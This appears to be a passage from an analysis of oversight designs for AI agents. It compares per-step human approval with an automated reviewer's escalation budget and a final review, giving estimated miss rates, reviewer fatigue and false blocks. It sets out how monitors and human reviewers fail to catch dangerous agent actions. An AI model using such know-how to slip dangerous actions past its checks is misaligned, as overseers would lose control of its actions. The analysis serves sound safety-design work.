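Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, all of which someone could check, and on average one is dangerous. A hundred such tasks would contain about 100 dangerous actions. The comparison below is between approval at every step and a budget of ten escalations plus one final review. It rests on these assumptions:

- Reading times come from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A short prompt takes 16.3 seconds, and a fuller one that explains the consequences takes 33.2 seconds.
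- An automated reviewer chooses the escalations and misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions. At a false block rate of 0.4 per cent it would escalate about five actions per task, and would exceed ten in only about 1 per cent of tasks. The time allows for all ten, each with the fuller prompt.
- Half of the dangerous actions affect only staged files, so the final review can still reverse them. The rest take effect at once.
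- The final review takes 30 minutes.
- An alert reviewer approves 55 per cent of dangerous actions with the short prompt and 24.2 per cent with the fuller one, as in the same experiment, and catches half of the harmful changes in the final review.
- A careless reviewer behaves like Anthropic's testers, catching 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that, whichever prompt they see. They catch 17 per cent of the harmful changes in the final review.

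The 50 per cent figures and the length of the final review are guesses. The last two columns show how many of the 100 dangerous actions do lasting harm.

| Design | Human time per task | Alert reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt at every step | 4 h 32 min | 55 | 94 |
| Fuller prompt at every step | 9 h 13 min | 24 | 94 |
| Ten escalations and a final review | 36 min | 28 | 79 |
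| Automatic blocks and a final review | 30 min | 13 | 16 |

In the budget with an alert reviewer, the automated reviewer misses 17 dangerous actions and escalates 83, of which the person approves 20. Half of the resulting 37 misses affect only staged files, and the final review catches half of those, which leaves 28. The expected number of misses per task falls from 0.55 with short prompts to 0.28, and human time falls by almost 90 per cent.

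A person who stayed alert for nine hours with the fuller prompt would do slightly better than the budget, but hardly anyone could stay alert that long. The table also leaves out wrongly refused actions. In the experiment, people refused 8.3 per cent of harmless requests even with the short prompt. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly refuse about 83 actions in a single task.

In the last row of the table, the person isn't involved until the end. If the automated reviewer blocks the actions it would have escalated, fewer dangerous ones go ahead because nobody can approve them by mistake. However, it also wrongly blocks about four safe actions per task. If the agent recovers from nine in ten of these false blocks, about a third of tasks still hit one it can't get past. Under these assumptions, having people answer escalations makes the work more likely to finish but less safe. Sending a person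 only the blocks the agent can't get past would keep most of the benefit and give that person fewer chances to approve something harmful.

The limit of ten escalations also doesn't grow with the length of the task. A 10,000-step task would include ten dangerous actions and, at the same threshold, about forty false alarms. On the bell curves used earlier, making the automated reviewer lenient enough to stay within ten escalations would raise its miss rate from 17 to about 40 per cent. The final reviewer would also have the same half hour to check perhaps ten times as many changes.
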